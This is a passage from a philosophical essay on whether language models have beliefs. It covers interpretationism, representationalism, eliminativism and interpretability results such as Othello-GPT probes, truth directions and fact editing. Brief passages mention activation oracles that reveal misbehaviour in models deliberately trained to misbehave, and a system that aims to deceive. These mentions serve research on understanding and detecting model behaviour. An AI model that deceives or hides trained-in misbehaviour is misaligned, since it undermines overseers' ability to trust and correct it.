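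An interpretationist can accept most of this. She never proposed to rely on a system's description of its own character, and a behavioural test exposed the bad attribution. She can add that Han and colleagues assumed traits and tasks are linked in models as they are in people. A model might be consistently cautious in its own way without describing itself as cautious people do, and researchers would have to look for that consistency in its choices across many tasks, not in a questionnaire. Researchers who infer goals from tests of preference face a similar problem. But the reply raises a difficulty, because a person's words about herself are some of the best evidence for her beliefs and desires. An interpretationist who sets aside whichever words fail to match conduct must be able to say beforehand which ones she will count.

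Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that she might draw the line between a model's statements about a case and its statements about itself. Their strong models' statements about a patient or a player predicted their decisions in that case well, while the statements Han and colleagues' models made about themselves predicted little. A model must assess the same profile to say how likely a disease is and to decide whether to screen for it. But it can call itself agreeable without assessing anything it has done, since human writing is full of people who say such things. The two studies tested different models, though, and Han and colleagues left out models that reason at length before they answer, so the models may also explain the difference.

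## The view that a model's internals can confirm or refute the posits

Smolin and Wilder inferred each model's degree of belief from its answers alone. Representationalism holds that having a belief or desire means having an internal state with the right content and causal role. On this view, a model that believes a patient has kidney disease must contain a state that is about the disease and helps produce the model's answers. Researchers who find such a state in the activations have evidence for the belief that they could not get by asking the model more questions. If there is no such state, the model does not have the belief, however well the attribution predicts its answers.

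### Solving for Karl

In 1974 the American philosopher David Lewis imagined an investigator who knows every useful physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis was replying to Davidson, who had set a similar problem the year before but had allowed the investigator only facts about behaviour.

Lewis admitted that this was not a "real-life task", since nobody knows that much about anybody's brain. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the task is much more realistic for AI systems, because researchers can know almost everything about the algorithm a system runs, including what it would do in conditions that have never arisen. Chalmers therefore replaces Lewis's physical facts with computational ones. For a neural network,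 these are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein write that people have "perfect internal access" to language models, while the behavioural evidence is much more limited than it is for humans. They expect this to make the question of belief easier for representationalists to settle than for interpretationists. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains why behaviour might be a poor guide. Economists can find out how likely a person thinks an event is by paying her for the accuracy of her forecast. Suppose she announces a probability x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. If her real degree of belief is p, her expected payment changes with x at the rate 2(p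 − x), so it is highest when x = p. A model cannot receive the money and may not care about it, so this method may not reveal what it believes.

This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the best models' decisions largely agreed with the probabilities those models gave, although the models were not paid. Language models also now carry out long programming tasks, in which observers can watch them plan, test and revise. But even if behaviour is informative, the case for examining a model's internals requires only that they contain further evidence and that somebody can work out what the numbers in them represent.

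Chalmers would like the result to be a thought log, a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. His sample log for a system playing chess records, in order, the goal of winning, the judgement with credence (degree of belief) 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A complete log may be impossible because someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which would make the list endless. Chalmers suggests logging only the most significant attitudes, or only occurrent ones, which are active at the time. In a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes, and weights would encode standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

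Every entry in a thought log needs both a proposition and an attitude. If a log showed only that the concepts of killing and of humans were active, a reader could not tell whether the system was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it showed only the proposition that an earthquake had struck a city, the reader could not tell whether the system believed this or was trying to bring it about. Chalmers sees thought logging as a long-term project, and he would later extend it to the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it.

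### What makes an activation about something

To turn a model's activations into a log of its beliefs and goals, a researcher needs a theory of which internal states have which contents. Philosophers call this a psychosemantics, and nobody has a complete one. Chalmers finds two principles in most proposed theories. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or training. For example, neurons in the visual system that fire when there is an edge at a certain angle represent edges at that angle. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on what it brings about. For example, a system desires p, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring about p if its beliefs were true.

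Researchers who study activations rely on both principles, often without naming them. Anthropic trained a second network to break down the activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet into 34 million features, of which only about a hundred were active at a time. One feature was active mostly on text that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it, which is evidence from information. When the researchers amplified that feature, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge, which is evidence from use. But the feature corresponds at best to a concept, and other bridges can activate it too. A log would need propositions such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large", and nobody expects to find a separate feature for each one.

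Neither principle seems sufficient by itself. An edge detector correlates with edges, but it is hard to say what a state must correlate with to represent addition or democracy. Use is a better guide to abstract concepts, but several contents may fit the same use. Chalmers notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two principles.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider further conditions for representation. Some philosophers require the relations among a system's states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Others require that some process selected the states for carrying their information, as evolution selected the states that toads use to detect small, dark, moving things. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models meet these conditions to a considerable degree. In models trained only on text, the relations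 among colour words partly match people's judgements of how similar the colours are, and training is a kind of selection. A sceptic will object that training selects for predicting text, not for representing the world. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may help a model predict text, since a system that has to continue a physics textbook will do better with some grasp of physics.

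A model's internals may still not settle the content of its beliefs. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that someone on a planet where another substance looks and behaves exactly like water would not have beliefs about water, even if she were internally just like one of us. If he is right, an investigator could know everything inside a system and still not know what its beliefs are about. Chalmers would also give the investigator the facts about the environment, or let her use descriptions that apply on either planet, such as "the clear liquid around here". This was not an obstacle in the experiments below, because the researchers knew everything about the small world involved.

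### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when it is reasonable to call an internal state belief-like. They have in mind an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model then uses in generating text. They propose four conditions, accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which a state can meet by degrees.

To test accuracy, a researcher takes sentences whose truth is settled and which the model ought to know about, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and checks that what she decodes from the activations is mostly right. If a model has beliefs, its true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well, and a tag that was usually wrong would not explain this. The condition allows for models being wrong about some things. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it with interpreting a stranger's language,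 where an interpreter starts by assuming that the stranger is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. Accuracy is not enough, because in any usable set of sentences truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. A probe may learn one of these instead, and probes trained for accuracy have failed when researchers added sentences containing "not".

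Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs fit together and extend to logical combinations of sentences. The researcher can check that the probe treats equivalent sentences alike, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", or "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" and the same sentence with its halves swapped. She can also check that a sentence and its negation do not both come out as likely, even when she does not know which is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for "even" and "odd" add up to one. Many things other than the model's beliefs are coherent, so a probe could pass this test by tracking something else, such as what most Westerners believe.

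Uniformity requires that the same method of decoding work across different subjects. To test it, a researcher might train a probe on sentences about cities and try it on sentences about plants or numbers. Only if the probe works in all these areas can she use it to find out what a model believes about a question whose answer nobody knows, which is when it would be most useful. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity in current models. They also say that this condition concerns usefulness to researchers. A model might keep track of truth in a different way for each subject, and they allow that it would then have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation. So when uniformity fails, we may learn more about the researchers' methods than about the model.

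The use condition requires the model to draw on the state as one draws on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" in the direction that stands for falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper instead, it was using the representation as a belief. The test is harder to apply outside such simple cases, because a belief's effect depends on what else the system is doing. For example, true beliefs help both a system that aims to deceive and one that aims to tell the truth, but the two systems write different things.

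### A board inside a model trained on moves

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by using Othello, because they know what the correct output is. Two players take turns placing discs, which are black on one side and white on the other, on a board of 64 tiles. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour can therefore depend on moves made long after it was placed.

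In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer language model, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had sixty tokens, one for each tile on which players can place a disc. They did not tell the model the rules, that there was a board, or that some tiles are next to others. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. When Li and colleagues gave it part of an unseen game, its top prediction for the next move was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained model. For another version, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, the figure was 5.17 per cent.

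Li and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to predict legal Othello moves by memorising games. Every game starts with one of four moves, so they removed all games with one of these openings, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. The model's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Memorising whole games could not explain this, so they posited that the model was keeping track of the board.

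Li and colleagues tested this by training probes to predict whether a particular tile was black, white or empty from the model's activations at one layer after a given series of moves. They first tried linear probes, which compute one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum. These probes did badly. They were wrong 20 to 23 per cent of the time, while linear probes trained on a network with random weights were wrong only 27 to 29 per cent of the time. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. The researchers then tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with two layers. It did little better than the linear probes on the network with random weights, but on the model trained on random games its error rate fell from 11.3 per cent at the first layer to 1.7 per cent at the seventh.

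Goldstein and Levinstein explain why even this low error rate does not show that the model represents the board. Suppose the activations only store the list of moves. In training, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from that list. The information would then be in the activations, but the model would not be using it to represent the board.

Li and colleagues therefore intervened on the model, changing its activations and observing how its predictions changed. They gave the model part of a game and picked a tile, for example E6, that held a white disc. They calculated how a small change to each activation would affect the probe's output, then adjusted all the activations together in small steps until the output for E6 was "black". Then they let the model continue its computation. Changing a single layer was not enough, because later layers drew on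 unaltered information about the earlier moves and partly undid the change. Changing five successive layers worked best.

The legal moves on the altered board differ from those on the real one, so the model's predictions should change in a specific way. If the altered board allowed N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the N moves the model rated most probable and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per case without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 errors per case is about six wrong moves in a hundred cases. Li and colleagues repeated the test on altered boards that no legal series of moves could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have seen games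 that led to those boards, yet it predicted the moves that the rules would allow on them.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reanalysed the model trained on random games and found that it represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent ("mine" or "yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained to tell mine, yours and empty apart were right 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer, while linear probes for black, white and empty never did better than 75 per cent.

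A little algebra shows how both results can hold for the same activations. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let s be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. A disc is black when m and s are equal, and white when they differ. Suppose some weighted sum am + bs + c were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. Black discs give a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. White discs give a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, so c < 0. This is a contradiction, so no weighted sum of m and s can give the colour. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply m by s, which is why Li and colleagues needed one. The error rates fit this account. A probe that always detected whether a tile was occupied, but had to guess the colour, would be wrong on about half of the 47 per cent of tiles that are occupied, or 23.5 per cent of all tiles,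 which is slightly more than the error Li and colleagues found with linear probes.

The new description made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could push a tile towards "mine", "yours" or "empty" by adding a single list of numbers to the activations, instead of adjusting them step by step. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per case and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without any intervention.

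Representationalists can use this as an example of what internals add. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black" and "white" into "mine" and "yours", so both descriptions of the model's board predict the same moves. Playing against the model could not decide between them, but its activations favour one. An interpretationist may answer that the two descriptions attribute the same beliefs about the game. That is true of their predictions, but the difference mattered to anyone who wanted to find the board in the activations and change it. The first failure also shows the risk of using internals to refute a posit. If Li and colleagues had stopped after their linear probes, they might have concluded that the model had no board, so a failed probe may mean that researchers looked for the right thing in the wrong form.

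Othello-GPT also shows that representationalists may attribute states where interpretationists would hesitate. Someone who knows the rules can predict the model's output by working out which moves are legal, without mentioning its beliefs, just as someone can predict a hospital calculator's recommendations from its formula. A representationalist, however, can point to an internal state that represents the board and guides the output. Even she may not count that state as a belief, since Goldstein and Levinstein point out that most versions of representationalism also require beliefs to interact with desires.

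An examination of Othello-GPT's activations refuted a narrower posit, that the model first works out the board and then the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes gave the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's legal moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in a game most empty tiles are legal moves, so the model may take a shortcut that does not need the whole board. But when Nanda and colleagues changed the board in late positions, the predictions still followed the change, with 0.112 errors per case on average. They suggest that the model has more than one way of finding moves and uses them together.

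Goldstein and Levinstein also report 2024 work suggesting that the model gets from the board to the moves by thousands of separate rules of thumb rather than a few general principles. They accept that this may make the model's behaviour look less psychological. We can still posit the board, but it does not support the picture of a player who sees the position and applies the rules to it.

Li and colleagues studied one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report accuracy of up to 99 per cent in what they call unsupervised grounding, which uses no labelled examples. They also found that the different models had learned similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the board representation was a quirk of one network.

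### Maps that failed

A model can predict almost perfectly without a consistent picture of the world its data describe. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) showed this with models trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through New York. The models had not learned a consistent map of the streets, although that was the obvious posit to explain why they nearly always proposed legal turns.

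Vafa and colleagues based their test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. Two sequences, such as two routes, are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The theorem implies that, for any system with a finite number of states, the groups of equivalent sequences match the states of the simplest machine that could produce the sequences. So a city's street corners can be recovered just from knowing which routes can follow which. A model with the right map should allow the same onward journeys after any two routes that end at the same corner, and for any two different corners, it should allow some onward journey from one but not the other.

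The models often failed both ways, although they had done well on earlier tests for a world model. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that do not exist, and the models navigated much worse when they had to take detours. The refutation came entirely from behaviour, because they compared what the models would accept after different routes and did not need to know how the activations encoded a corner.

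*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports the other failure. Vafa and a different group of colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets around their stars, and it learned to predict them well. To test whether it had discovered Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it a little further on new tasks that depend on the law, such as stating the force on a planet. A model that already used the law should have needed few examples to get these right. This model's answers did not follow the law, and the researchers concluded that it relied on rules of thumb specific to its original task. They call their method an "inductive bias probe", but they changed the weights and studied the outputs rather than reading activations as the Othello probes do, so the evidence was again behavioural.

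Johannes Kepler predicted the motion of planets without Newton's law. So the posit went beyond what the successful predictions supported, and a different kind of test showed that it was wrong. The attribution of one coherent map and one general law failed, but neither study shows that a model has no accurate internal states about its subject. Many people who live in a city have an inconsistent mental map of it and still have true beliefs about how to get to work.

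Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that when results of this sort are negative, the representations may still be present but extremely complicated and dependent on context. This could be right, but a representationalist who always gives this answer makes her posit impossible to refute. To make it testable, she would need to say what such a representation looks like and find it by intervention, as Nanda and colleagues did with "mine" and "yours".

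### From board games to chatbots

Researchers who train a probe on an Othello model know the true state of the board at every move. Nobody has such a complete record for most of what a chatbot might believe. Chalmers adds that the usual method needs a separate probe for every proposition, so it cannot find a belief that nobody thought to look for. It is also unclear how to apply the method to goals.

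Several lines of work reduce these difficulties. In 2024 experiments that Chalmers describes, Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to pick out names in a text and another to pick out countries. A third probe matched each name with the country the model had linked to it, by comparing values that the activations for linked items share. From a text about several people, the researchers could decode propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without training a probe for that sentence. This is a small step towards a log, since it produces whole propositions from reusable parts, although only of a few kinds that the researchers chose in advance.

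Adam Shai and colleagues looked for degrees of belief in models they trained in 2024 on sequences generated by a process whose state the models never saw. Suppose someone picks either a fair coin or a coin that lands heads three times in four, each with probability one half, and then tosses it repeatedly. The probability that she picked the biased coin is 0.6 after one head and about 0.69 after two. A perfect predictor would keep track of this probability, because the chance of another head depends on it. Shai and colleagues compared their models' activations with the probabilities that a perfect predictor would assign to the hidden states of much more complicated processes. The activations had the same geometrical arrangement as the probabilities, even where this was a fractal. A quantity similar to Smolin and Wilder's z thus appeared in the activations, though in small models trained on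 artificial data.

Research on commercial models has also moved from studying single states to studying the steps that connect them. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced which features in Claude 3.5 Haiku led to which others as it produced an answer. When the model wrote rhyming verse, features for a possible rhyme word became active before it wrote the line ending in that word, which is some evidence of a plan. They also found the same features active for the same concepts in English, French and Chinese. For a representationalist this is more valuable than another accurate probe, because beliefs are supposed to combine in reasoning, and a probe finds them only one at a time.

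Goldstein and Levinstein also mention activation oracles, language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one use, researchers asked oracles about networks deliberately trained to misbehave, and the answers revealed the misbehaviour. A researcher can ask an oracle any question, so she does not need a list of propositions in advance. But the answers also come from a language model, so she has to check them by some other means.

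Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence for internal representations is strong, but that whether models have beliefs and desires is still an open question. Their main doubt concerns stability. Small changes in wording can make a model behave quite differently, and a state that guided its answers under one wording but not another would hardly play the causal role of a belief. They consider the reply that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Researchers can test this by checking whether a state they find in one conversation still has the same effects when the prompt changes.

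## The view that the internals will show the posits to be false

Representationalists expect some attributions to fail and others to succeed when researchers look inside a model, whereas eliminativists expect a general failure. On their view, folk psychology is a false theory, and a full account of what goes on inside a thinking system will contain nothing that deserves the name "belief". They developed the argument about people, long before chatbots. But their best-known example was a small neural network, and researchers can now look for the same features in very large ones.

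### Folk psychology as a theory that could be false

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces the view partly to Sellars. He thought the theory in his story was correct, but if people's conception of the mind is a theory, it could in principle be false. Paul Feyerabend wrote in 1963 that it might be radically false. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland argued in detail that it is, and that beliefs and desires do not exist.

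Churchland first argues that folk psychology has the form of a scientific theory, with laws. One law is that someone who fears that p wants p not to be the case. Another is that someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will believe q unless she is confused or distracted. Physicists say that a body "has a mass of n kilograms" and replace n with a number, while ordinary people say that someone "believes that p" and replace p with a proposition. The laws of physics rely on relations between numbers, and those of folk psychology rely on relations between propositions, such as one following from another. So the laws of folk psychology could be wrong, as a law about gases could be.

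He then judges folk psychology as he would any other theory. It leaves much unexplained, including sleep, mental illness, how infants learn, and how a fielder runs to where a ball will land. It has hardly changed since Sophocles. It also covers less than it once did. People used to explain the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but they now apply such explanations literally only to themselves and the higher animals. Finally, it stands apart from physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience, which fit together and already explain much about the senses and movement. Churchland concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

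The unexplained phenomena are weak evidence against the posits by themselves, since a theory that doesn't explain sleep can still correctly explain why Anna went to the station. The isolation from other sciences matters more, especially for language models. The weights and some arithmetic determine every probability that a model computes, and beliefs do not appear in that account. But molecules do not appear in a list of a gas's pressures and volumes either, though the gas is made of them. An eliminativist still has to show that nothing in the arithmetic could be a belief.

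### Seventeen propositions in two small networks

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if a certain type of neural network is the right model of human memory, there are no beliefs. Connectionism is the programme of modelling the mind with such networks. They defended only the conditional, and thought it was too early to say whether the networks were right. They also noted that a reader who finds it absurd to deny beliefs can conclude instead that the networks are the wrong model.

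According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology requires beliefs to be meaningful, to cause other beliefs and actions, and to be functionally discrete. They call these requirements propositional modularity. Discreteness means that a person can gain or lose one belief while the others stay as they are. Henry might forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. It also means that one belief can lead to a conclusion or action while another that could have led to it plays no part. Suppose the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about whether he reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

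Ramsey and colleagues' example, Network A, had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. That makes 68 weights plus one bias (a number added to a unit's total whatever the input) for each hidden and output unit, 73 numbers in all. They encoded each proposition as sixteen binary digits. For "Dogs have fur", the first eight digits, 11000011, stood for dogs and the last eight, 00001111, for fur. They trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills", until its output was always above 0.9 for the true ones and below 0.1 for the false ones. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which they had left out of the training.

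They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of model, which gives each proposition its own labelled node, anyone could point to the node for the extra proposition. But Networks A and B differed throughout, and none of the differences represented the proposition that fish have eggs.

In such a network, many weights help to produce each answer, and each weight helps to store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used a particular proposition on a given occasion, although we can ask whether Clouseau used what he knew about the train. They add that countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur without sharing any feature that can be described in terms of weights and units. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a real kind,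 about which we can generalise. If human memory works like Network A, there is no such kind, and nothing in people is a belief.

Ramsey and colleagues' argument depends on an inference from how the network stores propositions to how it functions. They observe that the network spreads each proposition over many weights and that each weight helps store many propositions. They infer that the network has no separate state for each proposition, one that could change or act alone. This does not follow, and they come close to admitting it. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory so that nobody could find it by looking, yet someone who knew the right addresses could erase that sentence alone. They accept that a neural network might contain a hidden scheme of this sort, and that if someone discovered one, their argument "would be seriously undermined", but they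 leave it to their critics to show that such a scheme is likely.

The inference from the absence of separate states to the absence of beliefs is less secure than the word "eliminativism" suggests. When chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from burning things, they concluded that it had never existed, but when astronomers gave up Ptolemy's system, they concluded only that he had been wrong about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart. They suggest asking whether anything in the new theory is similar enough to the old posit, and they call the answer a judgement call. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares beliefs with tables and chairs, which do not cease to exist because a science has no use for middle-sized objects. Interpretationists deny that folk psychology makes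 any claim about how memory stores things, so on their view no discovery about Clouseau's brain would show that he lacks beliefs.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where a large language model stored one fact and to change that fact alone. Chalmers describes the best-known case, which concerns GPT-J, a model with about six billion weights. GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the answer was no longer "Paris", then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. It did so just before the output, as one would expect, and also at certain points in the middle layers, which the researchers took to be where the model retrieved the fact.

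They then rewrote it. In each layer the model multiplies a list of activations by a large table of weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to a different kind of language model, explains how such a table can work as a memory that takes in one list of numbers, the key, and returns another, the value. Here the key is the list of activations that the model computes at the last token of "The Eiffel Tower". Meng and colleagues searched for a value that would make the model answer "Rome", then changed the table so that the key produced that value. To do this, they added to the table the product of a single column of numbers and a single row. GPT-J's table has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, so 20,480 numbers were enough to specify a change to as many as 67 million weights.

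A network's facts can be spread over all its weights and still be changed one at a time, which matters for the argument about Network A. Suppose a memory has two weights, multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The activations are (0.6, 0.8) for the Eiffel Tower and (0.8, −0.6) for the Colosseum, and an output of 5 stands for Paris and 10 for Rome. With weights of 11 and −2, the Eiffel Tower gives 6.6 − 1.6 = 5 and the Colosseum gives 8.8 + 1.2 = 10. If we change the weights to 14 and 2, the Eiffel Tower gives 8.4 + 1.6 = 10 and the Colosseum still gives 11.2 − 1.2 = 10. Each weight helps to store both facts, and both weights have changed, but only the stored location of the Eiffel Tower is different.

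The example works perfectly because the two lists of activations are at right angles, so multiplying them item by item and adding gives zero. The same edit would shift a third subject with activations (1, 0) from 11 to 14. In a real model, how cleanly an edit works therefore depends on how differently the model represents different subjects. Discreteness in the sense of Ramsey and colleagues becomes a matter of degree that researchers can measure.

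After the edit, GPT-J said that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, and it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. The advice is closer to what a belief should produce, since the edit had targeted only the answer about location. But the edit worked in only one direction. When the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Critics also found that such edits did not carry over to other words for the same thing, so the model treated "cheese" and "fromage" separately. Meng and colleagues acknowledged the problem of direction in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), noting that GPT stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. They also warned that an edited model will produce further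 "facts" that sound plausible but have no basis.

These failures are awkward for anyone calling the edited item a belief, because the two sentences about Seattle express the same proposition. But they do not support Ramsey and colleagues either. Network A was supposed to contain nothing as separate as a belief, whereas Meng and colleagues changed something more separate than a belief. Their edit linked one phrase to one continuation and left the same fact in another order untouched. Folk psychology can tolerate some failures like these. Henry may learn that the keys are in the refrigerator without concluding that they are not in his jacket. People also recall things better in one direction than the other. A student may be able to translate a foreign word into English but not think of it when she starts from the English, though she will usually recognise it when she sees it. So a fairer test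 would ask the edited model whether Rome contains the Eiffel Tower, as well as prompting it for the tower's name.

A successful edit also doesn't show how training stored the original fact, since researchers can write a separate item into a network that had none there before. This kind of edit adds multiples of a single list of numbers to the rows of the table. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that someone who examines the weights can use this regularity to identify which layer was edited, and can use the altered table to identify which relation the edit concerned, such as being located somewhere. Facts that the model learned in training need not share this recognisable form. The edits do establish that facts can be changed separately even when their storage is widely spread, and that is enough to block the inference from Network A.

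### Looking for a truth direction

Ramsey and colleagues also considered whether a belief might be a pattern of activations. "Dogs have fur" produces activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12 in Network A's four hidden units, and no other input produces exactly these. They objected that beliefs last. A reader has probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, without thinking about it today. But the pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence, and the network can have only one pattern at a time. The limit of one pattern at a time does not apply to language models, which keep activations for every token of a conversation. If a user tells a model that the keys are in the refrigerator, it can use this in later answers with no change to its weights, which Network A could not do. But a model has no activations about kangaroos before anybody mentions them, so a standing belief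 about them would have to be in the weights.

Ramsey and colleagues also rejected a version of that proposal that treats a standing belief as the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. They said that in a network like theirs, the dispositions to produce different patterns are inseparable. Edits to language models are evidence that large networks can keep such dispositions at least partly separate.

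Researchers have looked for a model's passing judgements in the form of a truth direction, a single weighted sum of the activations that would be high when the model treats a sentence as true and low when it treats it as false. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones, and the probes did very well on their data. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but none such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would give about 50. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

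Later work suggests a reason. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions. One separates true from false sentences in general, including sentences on new topics, and the other depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations vary with t along the general direction and with the product tn along the other. A probe that gives these directions the weights a and b has the score

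at + btn = t(a + bn).

For affirmative sentences the score is t(a + b), which has the right sign whenever a + b is positive, so training on affirmative sentences alone does not determine how the probe divides the weight between the two directions. For negated sentences the score is t(a − b). If a and b are about equal, the score is close to zero and the probe's accuracy is about chance. If b is larger than a, the probe classifies true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

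This explains how a probe could work so well and then fail so badly, but it doesn't fully explain the failures that Herrmann and Levinstein found after training on some negated sentences, since a probe trained on both negated and unnegated sentences has the information it needs to favour a. The size of the model may be part of the answer. According to Friedman and Duede, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argue that a clear linear structure for truth and falsity appears in sufficiently large language models. Probes they trained on one set of sentences worked on others, and by changing the activations they could make a model treat a true statement as false or vice versa.

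Friedman and Duede draw a more sceptical lesson from the same research. They doubt that a state would resemble anything in human mental life if part of it tracked the truth but the model seldom used that part. Their main worry concerns the distinction between believing something and accepting it for some purpose. A barrister preparing a defence may treat her client's innocence as settled in everything she writes without believing it. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across settings. A probe trained on true and false sentences would not tell the two apart, so researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what the model does.

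The search for a truth direction refuted the posit of a single tag for truth, in the form in which Azaria and Mitchell's probes read it, but it did not refute belief. The two directions that Bürger and colleagues describe keep the explanatory part of the posit, because one of them still separates true sentences from false ones on topics that played no part in finding it. That is closer to what happened to Ptolemy's planets than to what happened to phlogiston. It also weakens the claim that a network's states share nothing that corresponds to what it takes to be true. If Marks and Tegmark are right, thousands of sentences that have nothing else in common lie on the same side of one direction, and researchers can generalise about them. However, Ramsey and colleagues' claim was about what different networks have in common, and a direction inside one model does not answer it. The seven models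 that came to represent the Othello board in similar ways are better evidence on that point, though only for a board game.

Still, the evidence only partly supports the posits. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt whether models use the truth directions the way people use beliefs, and Friedman and Duede find no consensus on whether language models have beliefs at all. An eliminativist can also fairly ask how many more times researchers will revise the posit before admitting that they are describing something else.

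### Changing the vocabulary

Chalmers agrees with Paul and Patricia Churchland that belief and desire are crude categories, and he expects researchers to engineer better ones for AI systems. He calls these generalized propositional attitudes. They need not be belief or desire, and their objects need not be structured like sentences. Chalmers counts a mouse's internal map of its surroundings, which can be true or false even if no sentence captures it. He also counts the states of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. On this approach, a researcher can attribute models, goals and probabilities to a language model without first deciding whether it has a mind.

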